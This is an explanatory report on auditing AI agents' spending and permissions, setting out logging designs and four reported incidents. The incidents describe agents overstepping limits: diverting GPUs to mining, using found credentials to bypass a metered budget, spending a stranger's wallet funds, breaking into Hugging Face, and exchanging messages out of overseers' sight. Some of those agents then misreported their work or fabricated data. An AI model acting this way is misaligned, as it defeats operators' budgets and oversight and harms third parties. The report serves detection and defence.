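# Detecting unauthorised resource use by AI agents through audit logs

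## What is unauthorised resource use by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can run commands, search the web, start programs and call paid services, often for hours and without a person approving each step. These actions use processor time or incur fees from the model provider or outside services. Unauthorised resource use occurs when an agent uses computing power, money or tools beyond what the people running it allowed. The agent can exceed its permission in how it gained access to a resource, how much it used, or what it used the resource for.

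Security guidance tends to divide this subject into two risks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's 2026 list of top risks, summarised in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, has separate entries for excessive agency (roughly, more power to act than the job needs) and unbounded consumption. Unauthorised resource use overlaps with both, since an agent can exceed its powers, use too many resources, or do both.

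### A coding agent with 500 dollars

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to make a small language model better at writing short stories by Friday. The engineer allows it 500 dollars, one rented graphics processor (GPU) and a key to a large commercial model, which the agent may use only to grade the stories. Agents already do jobs of this kind. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU to improve models of up to four billion parameters. It put the rent at 2.50 to 3 dollars an hour, so 500 dollars would rent the GPU for about 165 to 200 hours. In one run, the agent worked for 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the calls to its own underlying model cost 4.62 dollars.

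An agent run is one execution of the agent on this job, from the first instruction to the final report. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it the instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines "harness" in much the same way. A tool call is a single requested action, such as running a script or fetching a page.

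Providers of commercial models bill by the token, a short chunk of text, and count both input and output. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that many providers set no limit on an account's tokens and only add up the usage at the end of a billing cycle, so the account's owner may learn of a surge late. Token counts also leave out part of the cost, because GPUs are rented by the hour and a tool that uses no tokens can still run without end. For this reason, the defence against resource-exhaustion attacks described in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) sets separate limits on the number, duration and data size of tool calls.

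To reach a paid service, the agent needs a credential, such as a password, key or temporary pass, that the service accepts as proof of who is asking. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes identity, from authorisation, which determines whether a particular action is allowed. It notes that an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a given request. For example, the engineer's key for grading stories would also work for writing them.

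Many designs put a gateway between the agent and the services it uses. The gateway is a server that model and tool requests must pass through, and it can check, price, record or refuse them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design in which the agents' only network route to the internet is the one to their model, and every action goes through the gateway.

The grant is the recorded permission that specifies which resources the agent may use, how much of them, for what task and until when. The budget, here 500 dollars, is the grant's limit on the amount. The audit log is a time-ordered record of actions and their costs, which the operator keeps so that someone other than the agent can check them later. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for this log because agents can misreport what they did. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of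 their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber describes agents that take an action nobody intended and then report that everything went fine. He advises firms to log every action in a store that the agent cannot alter.

### Channel, amount and purpose

With the log in one hand and the grant in the other, an auditor can put three questions to any piece of spending. Did the grant cover the channel, that is, the key, account, machine or tool through which the agent reached the resource, along with any conditions on its use? Did the amount stay within the budget? Did the spending serve the assigned task? A single "no" makes the use unauthorised, and the answers are independent of one another:

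| What the coding agent does | Channel | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a colleague's cloud key in a settings file and rents a second GPU for 40 dollars to train the small model faster | fails | passes | passes |
| Trains the small model on the GPU it was given until the bill reaches 640 dollars | passes | fails | passes |
| Spends 60 dollars of time on that same GPU training an unrelated model | passes | passes | fails |

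Conditions on a channel cause the most confusion. If the agent uses the grading key to write training stories, the cost may be trivial and the stories may improve the small model, as the job intended. The use still fails on channel, because the engineer allowed the key only for grading. (This could also be called a failure of purpose, but here "purpose" refers to the assigned task as a whole, and a restriction on one key is a condition on the channel.) A related gap appears when an agent buys something. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) observes that payment and budget checks can validate a purchase without determining whether the agent may then use what it bought. An agent that spends 20 granted dollars on a new cloud account has made a valid payment, but it now has a channel that nobody considered when writing the grant.

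Checking whether an agent has used more than its authorised amount is simple arithmetic if somebody adds up every charge in one place. Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined effect of many individually permitted calls among the field's main unsolved problems.

Purpose is the hardest criterion to establish from a record, because two identical charges can serve different ends. Resource use can also have an unauthorised purpose even when it costs almost nothing. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately drew agents into a conversation with each other. It went on for at least nine days, and during it the agents took up new goals of their own, such as developing a protocol for coordinating. The whole exchange had used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 60 cents at an assumed price of ten dollars per million tokens.

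Wasting resources is different from using them without authorisation. If the coding agent spends 450 dollars on failed training attempts and returns a model no better than the one it started with, the engineer has reason to be annoyed, but the spending was authorised because its channel, amount and purpose were all within the grant.

### Four causes that leave similar records

If the log shows 4,000 requests on the grading key between 2 and 3 a.m., compared with 50 in a normal hour, at least four things could have happened.

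One possibility is a runaway fault, in which the agent's script asks the commercial model for a score in a fixed format, fails to read the reply and asks again, with no limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a loop of this type in a project named LiteRAG, whose planning code keeps calling the model until it can parse the answer. An automated scan of 6,549 agent projects for that paper produced 74 potential findings of endless loops, and the failures affected 47 projects, or fewer than one in a hundred. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents of budget overrun from public bug reports on 21 software frameworks, and says that a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan cautions that the catalogue does not show how common the problem is, because the search looked only for failures.

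The agent may instead have exceeded its grant in order to finish the job. The Friday deadline is close, the stories are still bad, and it has started to produce training data with the grading key. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "overeager" for actions outside the authorised scope on an ordinary request, with no attacker involved. In about 7,500 runs, three coding products with permissive settings (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) took such actions in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. The rate for OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, was 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. On matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when its instructions stated the authorised scope, but did so in 17.1 per cent of runs without that statement. These figures are only a loose guide to spending, because the test counted unauthorised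 system changes and reads of sensitive files, not consumption. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that adapts its scenarios to draw out the behaviour, found it in 19.51 per cent of benign tasks. It also notes that the stated task can still pass as complete, so an engineer who inspects only the finished model would see nothing wrong.

Hostile input may also be the cause. The agent may have downloaded a dataset or an add-on containing hidden instructions and followed them, an attack known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation, because the agent uses the user's authority to act on text that has none. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to a popular agent program, cites a demonstration in which malicious add-ons triggered cascades of retries and raised token consumption up to ninefold. According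 to the same guide, a tool-call loop, an injected instruction and an untrimmed conversation history can all produce the same sudden surge.

Finally, the agent may have had nothing to do with it. Someone may have stolen the key and be using it, or reselling access to it, from elsewhere. Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers started using an exposed credential within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before the owner found out. The security firm CrowdStrike has observed that each call can look legitimate by itself, but the speed, frequency and context of the calls together reveal the misuse (Shivam, 2026, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*).

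The auditor does not need to know which of these happened to establish that something is wrong. Channel, amount and purpose can all be checked by comparing the record with the grant, without knowing what the agent intended. The verdicts can differ, because the retry loop stays inside the grant until the 500 dollars are gone, whereas a thief's requests violate the grant's purpose from the first one. But the auditor reaches each verdict from what was spent, where and on what. This helps because intentions are difficult to recover even from a full record. When an agent in the PostTrainBench experiments used an evaluation-only key to make training data, Rank and colleagues had its written reasoning, including a passage from hours earlier in which it acknowledged the restriction. They could still say only that the restriction had probably dropped out of the text the model could see.

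The right response depends on the cause. A retry loop needs a limit on attempts. An agent that overreached needs a key with narrower permissions, and the engineer has to decide whether to keep a model trained on data that the agent had no permission to create. After a prompt injection, the engineer urgently needs to find the poisoned file and every other agent that has read it, since another run on the same file may well have the same result. If the key is stolen, the engineer has to revoke it, because stopping the agent won't help. If a team mistakes the theft for a retry loop and only fixes the script, the charges will continue.

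### Prevention by a budget, detection by a log

Budgets and permissions can prevent unauthorised spending because the gateway checks each request against the remaining budget or a list of permitted tools and refuses it if it does not fit. A log helps only afterwards, when someone examines it. The main argument for prevention is speed. Shivam describes a case from May 2026 in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through a company's account in two minutes, before the service began to throttle them. Anyone reading the log the next morning would have identified the misuse, but far too late to stop it. Spending caps also have gaps. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal spending limits for agents, notes that its limits can block later calls but cannot stop a single call that is too expensive by itself.

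A budget cannot detect misuse that stays below the cap. The budget counter records only the amount left, so it shows 440 dollars whether the coding agent has spent 60 dollars on an unrelated model or on legitimate work. Ten agents with the same grant could each divert 40 dollars, 400 in all, without any of them coming near a limit. Lowering the cap has limited effect because it must still leave a margin for legitimate work that varies in cost, and small diversions can go unnoticed within that margin. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the system software beneath agents, states that a budget limits how much otherwise permissible work may run but does not authorise that work.

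Permissions can prevent some unauthorised use, such as the coding agent accessing the colleague's cloud account. But an agent with permission to use a GPU can, in practice, run almost anything on it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a control's location determines which operations it can monitor and which effects it can block. A gateway that handles the GPU rental cannot monitor what the agent trains on it.

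The same limit applies to a log collected only at the gateway, and even a complete log is useful for detection only if someone examines it. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' break-ins at other organisations in 2026 and still did not catch them. To detect the $60 of diverted GPU time, the auditor would need a record of the commands the agent ran on the machine as well as the rent, and would have to compare those commands with the task in the grant.

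## How have cases of unauthorised use come to light?

Developers have described four cases in enough detail to compare what the agents used, which record revealed it, how long discovery took, and whether the channel, amount or purpose was unauthorised. Spending limits revealed none of these cases.

| Case | What the agents used | Record that revealed it | Time to discovery | Test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
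| Mining during the training of ROME | GPUs provided for training, and outgoing network connections | Firewall alerts, later matched to the agent's traces | Not stated | Purpose for the GPUs, channel for the connections |
| Unmetered calls in an RSIGym experiment | Credentials meant for running the agent's own model | The trace and service activity, read during the run | Early in the run, after 15 requests | Channel |
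| Test currency from a stranger's account | Network fees charged to that account | Stored model activity, reviewed later | 91 days | Channel |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Accounts and servers of other organisations | Suspicious activity on OpenAI's internal systems | 8 days after the break-in began, 54 after the first warning | Channel |

### Mining on GPUs meant for training

ROME is an open agent model from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times inside an isolated environment (a sandbox), a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. *Let It Flow* (ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, 2025) describes how the team discovered unauthorised activity during some of these attempts. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall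 flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing large amounts of calculation.

The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident. They reasonably suspected a badly configured rule for outgoing traffic or an intruder, since an intruder and a misbehaving agent can leave the same firewall entries. But the violations kept returning at irregular times and across several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its system measurements and the training traces. The odd traffic consistently occurred during episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code, and the model logs for those episodes contained the calls that had led to it. The agent's tasks neither included instructions to make these calls nor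 required them.

The match is good evidence that the agent produced the traffic, but the evidence that it was mining is weaker. The team reports observing the agent divert GPUs to mining, which took computing power away from training and raised costs. However, its account of the discovery describes the original traffic only as "consistent with" mining and gives no GPU-hours, sum of money or dates, so readers cannot tell how long any mining lasted.

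It is also unclear where the agent got the idea of mining. The team regards the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning and points out that no prompt mentioned it, which rules out the instructions as the source. But the timing of the traffic cannot show whether the agent got the idea from a file or web page it read during the task, which would make this a case of hostile input.

The agent was allowed to use the GPUs, so the mining used an authorised channel for an unauthorised purpose, as did the coding agent that trained an unrelated model on its own GPU. The outgoing connections were unauthorised in both purpose and channel, because they also crossed the sandbox boundary. One of them opened a route for remote access from an outside address. Without a figure for the GPU time, nobody outside the team can judge how much the mining used.

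The team says its first signal came from security equipment, not from its training curves, the graphs developers use to follow a model's progress. Diverted GPU time might slow a training run, but so do many other things. If the mining had produced no suspicious traffic, someone would have had to notice the missing computing time or read the traces without an alarm to prompt them.

### Fifteen calls that the ledger never saw

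*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave agents almost the same job as the coding agent with 500 dollars, and in most runs the same budget. Each agent had to improve a smaller AI model's score on a benchmark. The agent worked in a container (an isolated workspace) without a GPU and bought everything expensive from five services, one each for training models, running the trained models, accessing large commercial models, scoring results and renting sandboxes.

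A shared authorisation service controls spending. It issues a platform key for each run and stores the key's permissions and budget. When the agent calls one of the five services, that service checks with the authorisation service that the key permits the call and that money remains. The called service then does the work and reports the cost, and the authorisation service records it in an itemised ledger. Once the budget is gone, the agent cannot start anything that costs money, and any training in progress stops.

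The researchers can withdraw a whole service or restrict individual settings, such as which commercial models the agent may call. The agent can check its balance at any time. The services also keep their own records, including the data submitted for each training run and the full logs of each evaluation, so an auditor can see what a charge in the ledger paid for without relying on the agent's account.

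The platform withheld the outside providers' credentials from the agent, but the credentials for running the agent, which was also a commercial model, were available inside the container. The researchers billed the cost of running it separately from the 500 dollars. In one run, the agent Claude Opus 5 listed its environment variables (settings that programs read from the system around them) shortly after starting, and found these credentials. It used them to send requests to about 14 models, with scripts that checked its balance before and after each request. The balance did not change. The requests had bypassed both the budget and the rule that the only commercial model the agent could learn from was Opus 5 itself, called through the metered service.

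By the time the researchers stopped the run, the agent had made 15 successful requests, using about 102,000 tokens worth 0.06 dollars at list prices, or 0.012 per cent of the 500-dollar budget. The ledger did not record the requests, because it receives its entries from the five services and none of them went through one. Even if it had recorded them, six cents would have gone unnoticed among legitimate runs whose costs differed by hundreds of dollars.

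The agent got the answers through an unauthorised channel. The amount it used would be acceptable if someone added the six cents to the bill. Its purpose is harder to judge because the run ended before it did anything with the answers. It may only have been testing whether the route was free, or it may have been looking for cheap training data, which would have served the task.

Meng and colleagues discovered the case through a second AI agent that monitored every active run. It read each run's trace as the run progressed, along with the run's activity on every service, including its spending, and reported anything unusual to the researchers. After it reported the balance checks and requests, they stopped the run and excluded it from their results. They do not give the delay in minutes, but the monitored agent had not yet submitted a system. The trace was indispensable because the authorisation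 service could have recorded a series of balance queries, but not the requests that the agent made between them.

The researchers also audited submitted systems after each run, partly by having a language model review the trace. Such an audit might have found the same requests, but only after the agent had finished spending. The researchers report one case that the live monitor caught, but no count of false alarms or search for cases it missed, so their results don't show how often it would catch such behaviour.

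In a different run, the researchers had switched off public internet access. The agent tried to send an evaluation job to a model address inside its own sandbox, where it could have recorded the incoming requests, but restrictions on the sandbox's ports and on outgoing addresses blocked the attempt.

### Test currency from a stranger's account

An agent can also spend somebody else's funds. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI was training an internal research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family on a coding task. The model had to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and deploy contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, to Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum. Sepolia's currency has no market value, but deploying a contract still requires a fee in that currency.

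OpenAI published an incident report in October. The company had supplied "no funded wallet" and had not permitted the model to spend from accounts it found independently, as quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. The model could deploy new contracts if it found no suitable existing ones, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. OpenAI had therefore permitted an action that cost money without providing any money to pay for it.

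The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* recounts that the model first tried to get test currency legitimately from faucets, which are websites that give it away, but failed. The model then searched 362 addresses that it could control with publicly known recovery phrases, and chose one with enough currency. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* adds that the model moved no currency to another wallet and the account lost only the fees for deploying the contracts.

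The model considered the question of permission in its written reasoning. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes a line in which the model asked whether using publicly known keys and funds was ethical, and answered that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and the currency valueless. But in its final report, the model presented the task as complete and left out that the fees had come from someone else's account, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

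OpenAI discovered the case on 25 September, 91 days after it happened. The Paypers says OpenAI found it during a review of earlier model activity, and The Free Press Journal says the discovery followed an expansion of OpenAI's monitoring that month. These accounts are compatible, as OpenAI had kept a record of what the model did in June but did not identify the problem in it until September. The payment was also publicly visible the whole time, because anyone can inspect transactions on a blockchain such as Sepolia's. That would have helped only someone who knew which account to check and that its owner had not made the payment.

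The spending served the model's task, but the model used an account it had no permission to use. OpenAI has withheld the amount spent and the wallet's address, but any payment would have exceeded the model's permissions because it had no authority to spend money.

The model did not have permission to take the coins, although the harm was arguably small because the recovery phrases were common knowledge and the coins were worthless. OpenAI concluded that a model is capable of substituting its own judgement of the likely harm for the account holder's permission. Nobody has shown that the model would have taken real money. The Free Press Journal relays a claim that it would have done so on the main Ethereum network, but one of the model's stated reasons for going ahead was that these coins had no value.

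ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a similar case that OpenAI had disclosed in September. A user had asked a model for earnings figures. The model searched for API keys (credentials for software services) that others had left exposed, and used them without authorisation. When it could not get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. This use fails on channel for the same reason as the wallet, and the final answer was again misleading about what had happened.

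### Warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face

In the cases so far, unauthorised use either set off an alarm that people noticed or was recorded but went unnoticed. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, people saw warnings several times, but the agents carried on. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes meant to have no open internet access, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

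OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the problem back to May, when agents began leaving each other notes on an internal server. OpenAI had given them credentials to fetch software packages from this server. The agents had not broken into it at this stage, but they were already using their access for a purpose OpenAI had not authorised. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using these notes and other agents reaching the internet without permission.

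The next warning came on 27 June, one day after agents had gained administrator access to the package server, when a security monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. The responders traced the activity to the right test and established that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. It was a test of hacking, which makes an alert about hacking easy to discount. Better logging would have made little difference at this point, because the tool had detected the behaviour quickly and the responders had found its source.

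The third warning came after the agents used the package server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and this time the responders found an unauthorised user account and signs of administrator-level control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, they also removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the vulnerable routes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. The repair had dealt with the flaws that the agents had used before, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

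Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported that the company had worked out that an autonomous agent system carried out the attack, but did not yet know its source. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, 22 days after the June alert. During the investigation, it found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company so that it could replace them. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been involved. It had not previously connected their activity on its systems with the break-in.

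Besides Hugging Face, the agents reached a customer of the computing company Modal Labs and an account on another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder reported an update in which OpenAI counted four affected accounts on four services, two of them with read-only access.

The channel was unauthorised, because neither OpenAI nor the owners had given the agents permission to use these accounts and servers. It is less clear whether the purpose was unauthorised too. OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests they had been set, so the agents were still pursuing their assigned task.

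OpenAI's staff had caught related behaviour three times before the break-in, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of those early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Zack Korman's complaint that OpenAI had all the logs and still did not catch the agents is fair about the break-in itself, but not about the earlier behaviour. The company needed a rule about which findings require a run to stop, and someone with the authority to apply it.

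### From training and testing to deployment

All four cases arose in training or testing, so they cannot show how often deployed agents misuse resources. ROME and the model that spent the test currency were still in training, the RSIGym run was a research experiment, and the Hugging Face break-in began in a security test. According to ITPro, OpenAI warned that the six incidents it published in September do not reflect how often its models misbehave. The public record also omits cases that developers failed to find or chose not to publish.

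The safeguards may differ too. The models in the Hugging Face tests ran without the security filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI says these safeguards would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is the company's assessment of its own controls, and recognising unsafe behaviour is only part of what is needed. The responders on 27 June had also found out what the agents were doing.

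Behaviour that a model learns in training can persist after that training run ends. OpenAI notes that the research agents which found a new way to exchange messages on 8 July had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Its investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These findings are a reason not to dismiss such behaviour as peculiar to the laboratory, though they do not prove that a finished product would behave the same way.

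Two of the cases arose from circumstances that are also common outside a laboratory. The Sepolia task required a payment that the grant did not cover. The first attempt to misuse OpenAI's package server, on 8 May, came from an agent that could not reach the online files it needed for a spreadsheet task. Deployed agents will often encounter missing passwords, empty accounts or blocked websites. The software that runs a deployed agent also needs credentials for the underlying model. If the agent can access those credentials, the deployment can have the same gap as RSIGym.

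Some remedies will not transfer easily to deployed agents. Protos reports that after the Sepolia case, OpenAI added safeguards against live internet access in such tasks and set its monitoring to alert security staff if a model gets online. These measures suit a training environment where nothing should reach the internet. A deployed agent that books travel or buys cloud services is online all day, so it would set off the alarm constantly. Its operator has to check which accounts the agent used and whether it was authorised to use them.

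The operator may also have fewer records to check. The ROME team could compare a firewall log with its own traces, and the RSIGym monitor read everything the agent wrote during the run. But a company that rents an agent from a supplier may receive only a bill and a list of requests. In the Sepolia case, the bill would not have helped, because the fees were charged to somebody else's account.

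## What should be logged, and at which points?

A bill and a list of requests show how much an agent spent, but rarely why. To learn more, the operator has to keep further records, and their contents depend on where they are made. When the coding agent asks the commercial model to grade a story, the request goes from the harness through the gateway to the provider, which adds it to the bill. When the agent trains the small model, a tool server (the program that offers the agent a tool and carries out its calls) starts a job on the GPU machine. Each of these systems can keep a log, but none of them can record everything.

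### Five places to record consumption

| Place | What it records | What it misses | Could the agent influence the entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Instructions, tool calls, results, written reasoning | What a program does after the agent starts it; use of a stolen key elsewhere | Yes, if it can reach the log file; it also writes the reasoning itself |
| Model gateway | Model, tokens, price, decision to allow or refuse | Work on the GPU; requests that take another route | It can avoid an entry by going around the gateway |
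| Tool server | The arguments that arrived and the work done | The reason for the call, and often which run made it | It chooses the arguments |
| Operating system and network | Programs, files, connections, processor time | The task and the grant; usually the content of encrypted traffic | Yes, with administrator rights on the machine; a firewall elsewhere is safer |
| Provider's bill | Everything charged to the account, including a thief's use | The purpose; anything charged to somebody else | Only by spending more or less |

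The harness can keep the fullest record because it handles both the model's text and the actions that follow. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that keeps such a record without changes to the agent's code. The package wraps each of the agent's public functions and writes one log entry when the function starts and another when it finishes or fails.

AgentTrace sorts its log entries into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers the functions the agent ran, with their duration and outcome. The cognitive surface covers prompts, replies and any reasoning the model wrote out. The contextual surface covers exchanges with outside systems such as websites, databases and files. All entries have a timestamp and shared identifiers, so an auditor can trace a piece of reasoning to the call it led to and then to the resulting web request. The paper presents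 a design and does not measure how much of an agent's activity the design captures.

Such a log sits inside the agent's own program, so it can miss what other programs do. If the agent writes a script and runs it separately, the wrappers would record the command that started the script but not the requests the script made. The agent in the RSIGym case used scripts for its 15 unmetered requests. AgentTrace also lets the agent continue when logging fails. This prevents logging faults from interrupting useful work, but an agent with a budget could then spend money without leaving a log entry.

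Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, use the same three surfaces but send the entries to a separate store, where agents can add entries but cannot read or change old ones. This protects entries once they are written but doesn't ensure that they are true. Zhang and colleagues note that a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning.

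The gateway is the natural place to record price and permission, because it counts the tokens and decides whether a request may proceed. But its record of the agent's work is incomplete. Wang (2026) says in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that planning, local tools and calls that bypass the gateway all need recording where they happen. Wang wrote this for TrueFoundry, which sells gateways, so the admission goes against the company's own interest.

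A tool server has the best evidence of what a tool did, but its log may not show which agent called it. Many agents reach their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that the agent and the MCP server often produce two unconnected records of the same call. If three agents each start a training job at about 2 p.m., the auditor has to guess from the timestamps which job belongs to which agent. The records can be linked if the agent's side sends an identifier with the request and the server copies it into its own log entry. The server should still check the caller's credential, because a faulty or dishonest caller could send the wrong identifier.

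The operating system's record is the most useful for the rented GPU because it shows which programs ran on the machine and for how long. AlSayyad and colleagues point to AgentSight, a system that matches a model's prompts with events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. They add that kernel-level records show little about why the agent acted. A kernel log could show that a program called train.py ran for 20 hours, but the auditor would need the harness log to learn what the agent was trying to train. Connecting the two logs is becoming easier, since a kernel-level recording tool can now add shared identifiers to logs that programs already write, as Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* reported in October 2026.

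The provider's bill arrives late and contains little detail, but it covers spending that never passed through the operator's own systems. A workable minimum for the coding agent is therefore a gateway log for the commercial model, an operating-system log for the GPU, a harness log for the agent's reasons, and both providers' bills to check the logs against.

### One complete record

Surapani and colleagues list what an audit record of a tool call should contain: the instruction behind the call, the permission in force, the inputs, the outputs, the chain of delegation at that moment, the policy decision (the gateway's response to the request and the rule that produced it), and links to the events that led to the call. Because the list is about permission, it has no separate fields for quantity and price, which an audit of spending needs.

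Suppose it is Wednesday afternoon and the small model's stories have earned poor grades. The agent uses the grading key to have the commercial model write better ones for training. With quantity and price added, and with invented prices, the record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Wednesday, 14:02:11 |
| Run | stories-07 |
| Agent | coding-agent-1, with no parent agent |
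| Delegated by | The engineer, from a named staff account |
| Grant | Version 1: 500 dollars, one GPU, commercial model for grading only, until Friday 18:00 |
| Tool and credential | Commercial model, through the grading key |
| Arguments | "Here are three stories that scored well. Write 40 more like them." |
| Quantity | 4,000 input tokens, 60,000 output tokens |
| Price | 1.52 dollars, at 5 dollars per million input tokens and 25 per million output tokens |
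| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 3: valid key, permitted model, 312.40 dollars left |
| Result | 40 stories, full text in restricted storage |
| Preceding action | Call 211: read the latest grades, average 4.1 out of 10 |

The use was unauthorised because the grant allows the key to be used only for grading. The gateway let the request through because rule 3 checks the key, the model and the balance, but not its content.

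If the arguments are missing, the record shows a valid key, a permitted model and a small charge, as it would for a grading call. The 60,000 output tokens look odd, since a grader usually reads a lot and writes little, but long written critiques could explain them. The auditor therefore cannot establish that the agent broke the condition on the key.

Without the grant, the auditor knows that the agent asked for 40 stories but not that it lacked permission. The log should also include the grant's version number. If the engineer decides on Thursday to let the agent use the key for writing, an auditor who checks only the current grant would wrongly clear Wednesday's call. The time of each request should be logged too, because a request that was authorised at 17:59 on Friday is unauthorised two minutes later.

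If the log entry omits the price, the auditor cannot add this call to the GPU rent and compare the total with 500 dollars. If it omits the quantity, nobody can check the total, and an error in the price list would go unnoticed. Without the run identifier, the auditor cannot tell which budget to charge if the engineer is running two agents.

If the log names the engineer who delegated the task, the auditor can ask whether the engineer approved the use in some other way, and whether the engineer had the authority to give the agent 500 dollars. The auditor also needs the agent's identity to tell whether the main agent or a helper made the call, and so which of them needs narrower permissions.

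The logged policy decision helps the auditor tell a faulty rule from a bypassed control. Here it shows that the gateway checked the request and that rule 3 is too loose. If the field were empty, the request might have bypassed the gateway, and tightening the rule would not help. Refused requests also need to be logged, even though they never appear on a bill, because an operator who kept only successful calls would not know about the attempts. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a calendar assistant that reads a meeting invitation containing a hidden request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The control refuses both the salary lookup and the email, and logs the rule it applied and the suspect source.

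An auditor would need the logged credential to tell whether the agent used the grading key or a colleague's, and the logged result to look for the 40 stories in the training data.

The link to the preceding action is the best evidence of purpose. Here it suggests that the agent was reacting to bad grades and trying to finish its job. If call 211 had instead opened a downloaded file containing an instruction to request 40 stories, the same charge would point to prompt injection. But the link shows only what came before, and the agent may have had some other reason. Surapani and colleagues warn that these links are the most expensive part of the record to store and search at scale.

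### The common format has no field for the grant

Operators who want to combine logs from several suppliers need a shared format. The main candidate comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its activity. OpenTelemetry calls the record of one timed operation a span, and its conventions for generative AI set the field names for spans covering model calls, agents and tools. Work on these conventions began in April 2024, according to Greptime.

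The conventions remain unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang found that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Datadog reported no stable version in its monthly summaries up to October.

OpenTelemetry's list of field names, *Gen AI*, covers much of the Wednesday record. It has fields for the agent, the conversation, the tool, its arguments and result, and the tokens used, with separate counts for cached input and reasoning. It has no fields for the price, the budget, the grant, the person who delegated the task or the policy decision. AgentTrace's published schema lacks these fields too, although AlSayyad and colleagues intend it for security and accountability as well as debugging. Both formats therefore record what happened, but not whether anyone had allowed it. An operator can add custom fields, as TrueFoundry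 does for cost, but another company's tools may not support them.

Following the conventions does not guarantee a useful record, because most fields are optional. The version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* from before the move has only two fields that are always required for a call to an agent, the operation type and the provider. It recommends token counts and leaves out message text unless the operator asks for it. According to Greptime, tool arguments are also recorded only where privacy rules permit. A default installation could therefore omit the field that exposed Wednesday's misuse.

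If a provider reports both the tokens used and the tokens billed, Greptime advises recording the billed number, which makes the log comparable with the invoice. The name of the field for output tokens has changed over time, so a spending report that adds up only the new field will omit any tokens that older programs recorded under the old name.

### Tracing a charge to a run and a person

Even a detailed log cannot be used to attribute costs to individual agents if the service they use cannot distinguish between them. Suppose three coding agents, each with a 500-dollar budget, share one key, and the provider's bill comes to 900 dollars. The bill is the same whether each agent spent 300 dollars or one exceeded its budget by spending 640 and the other two spent 130 each.

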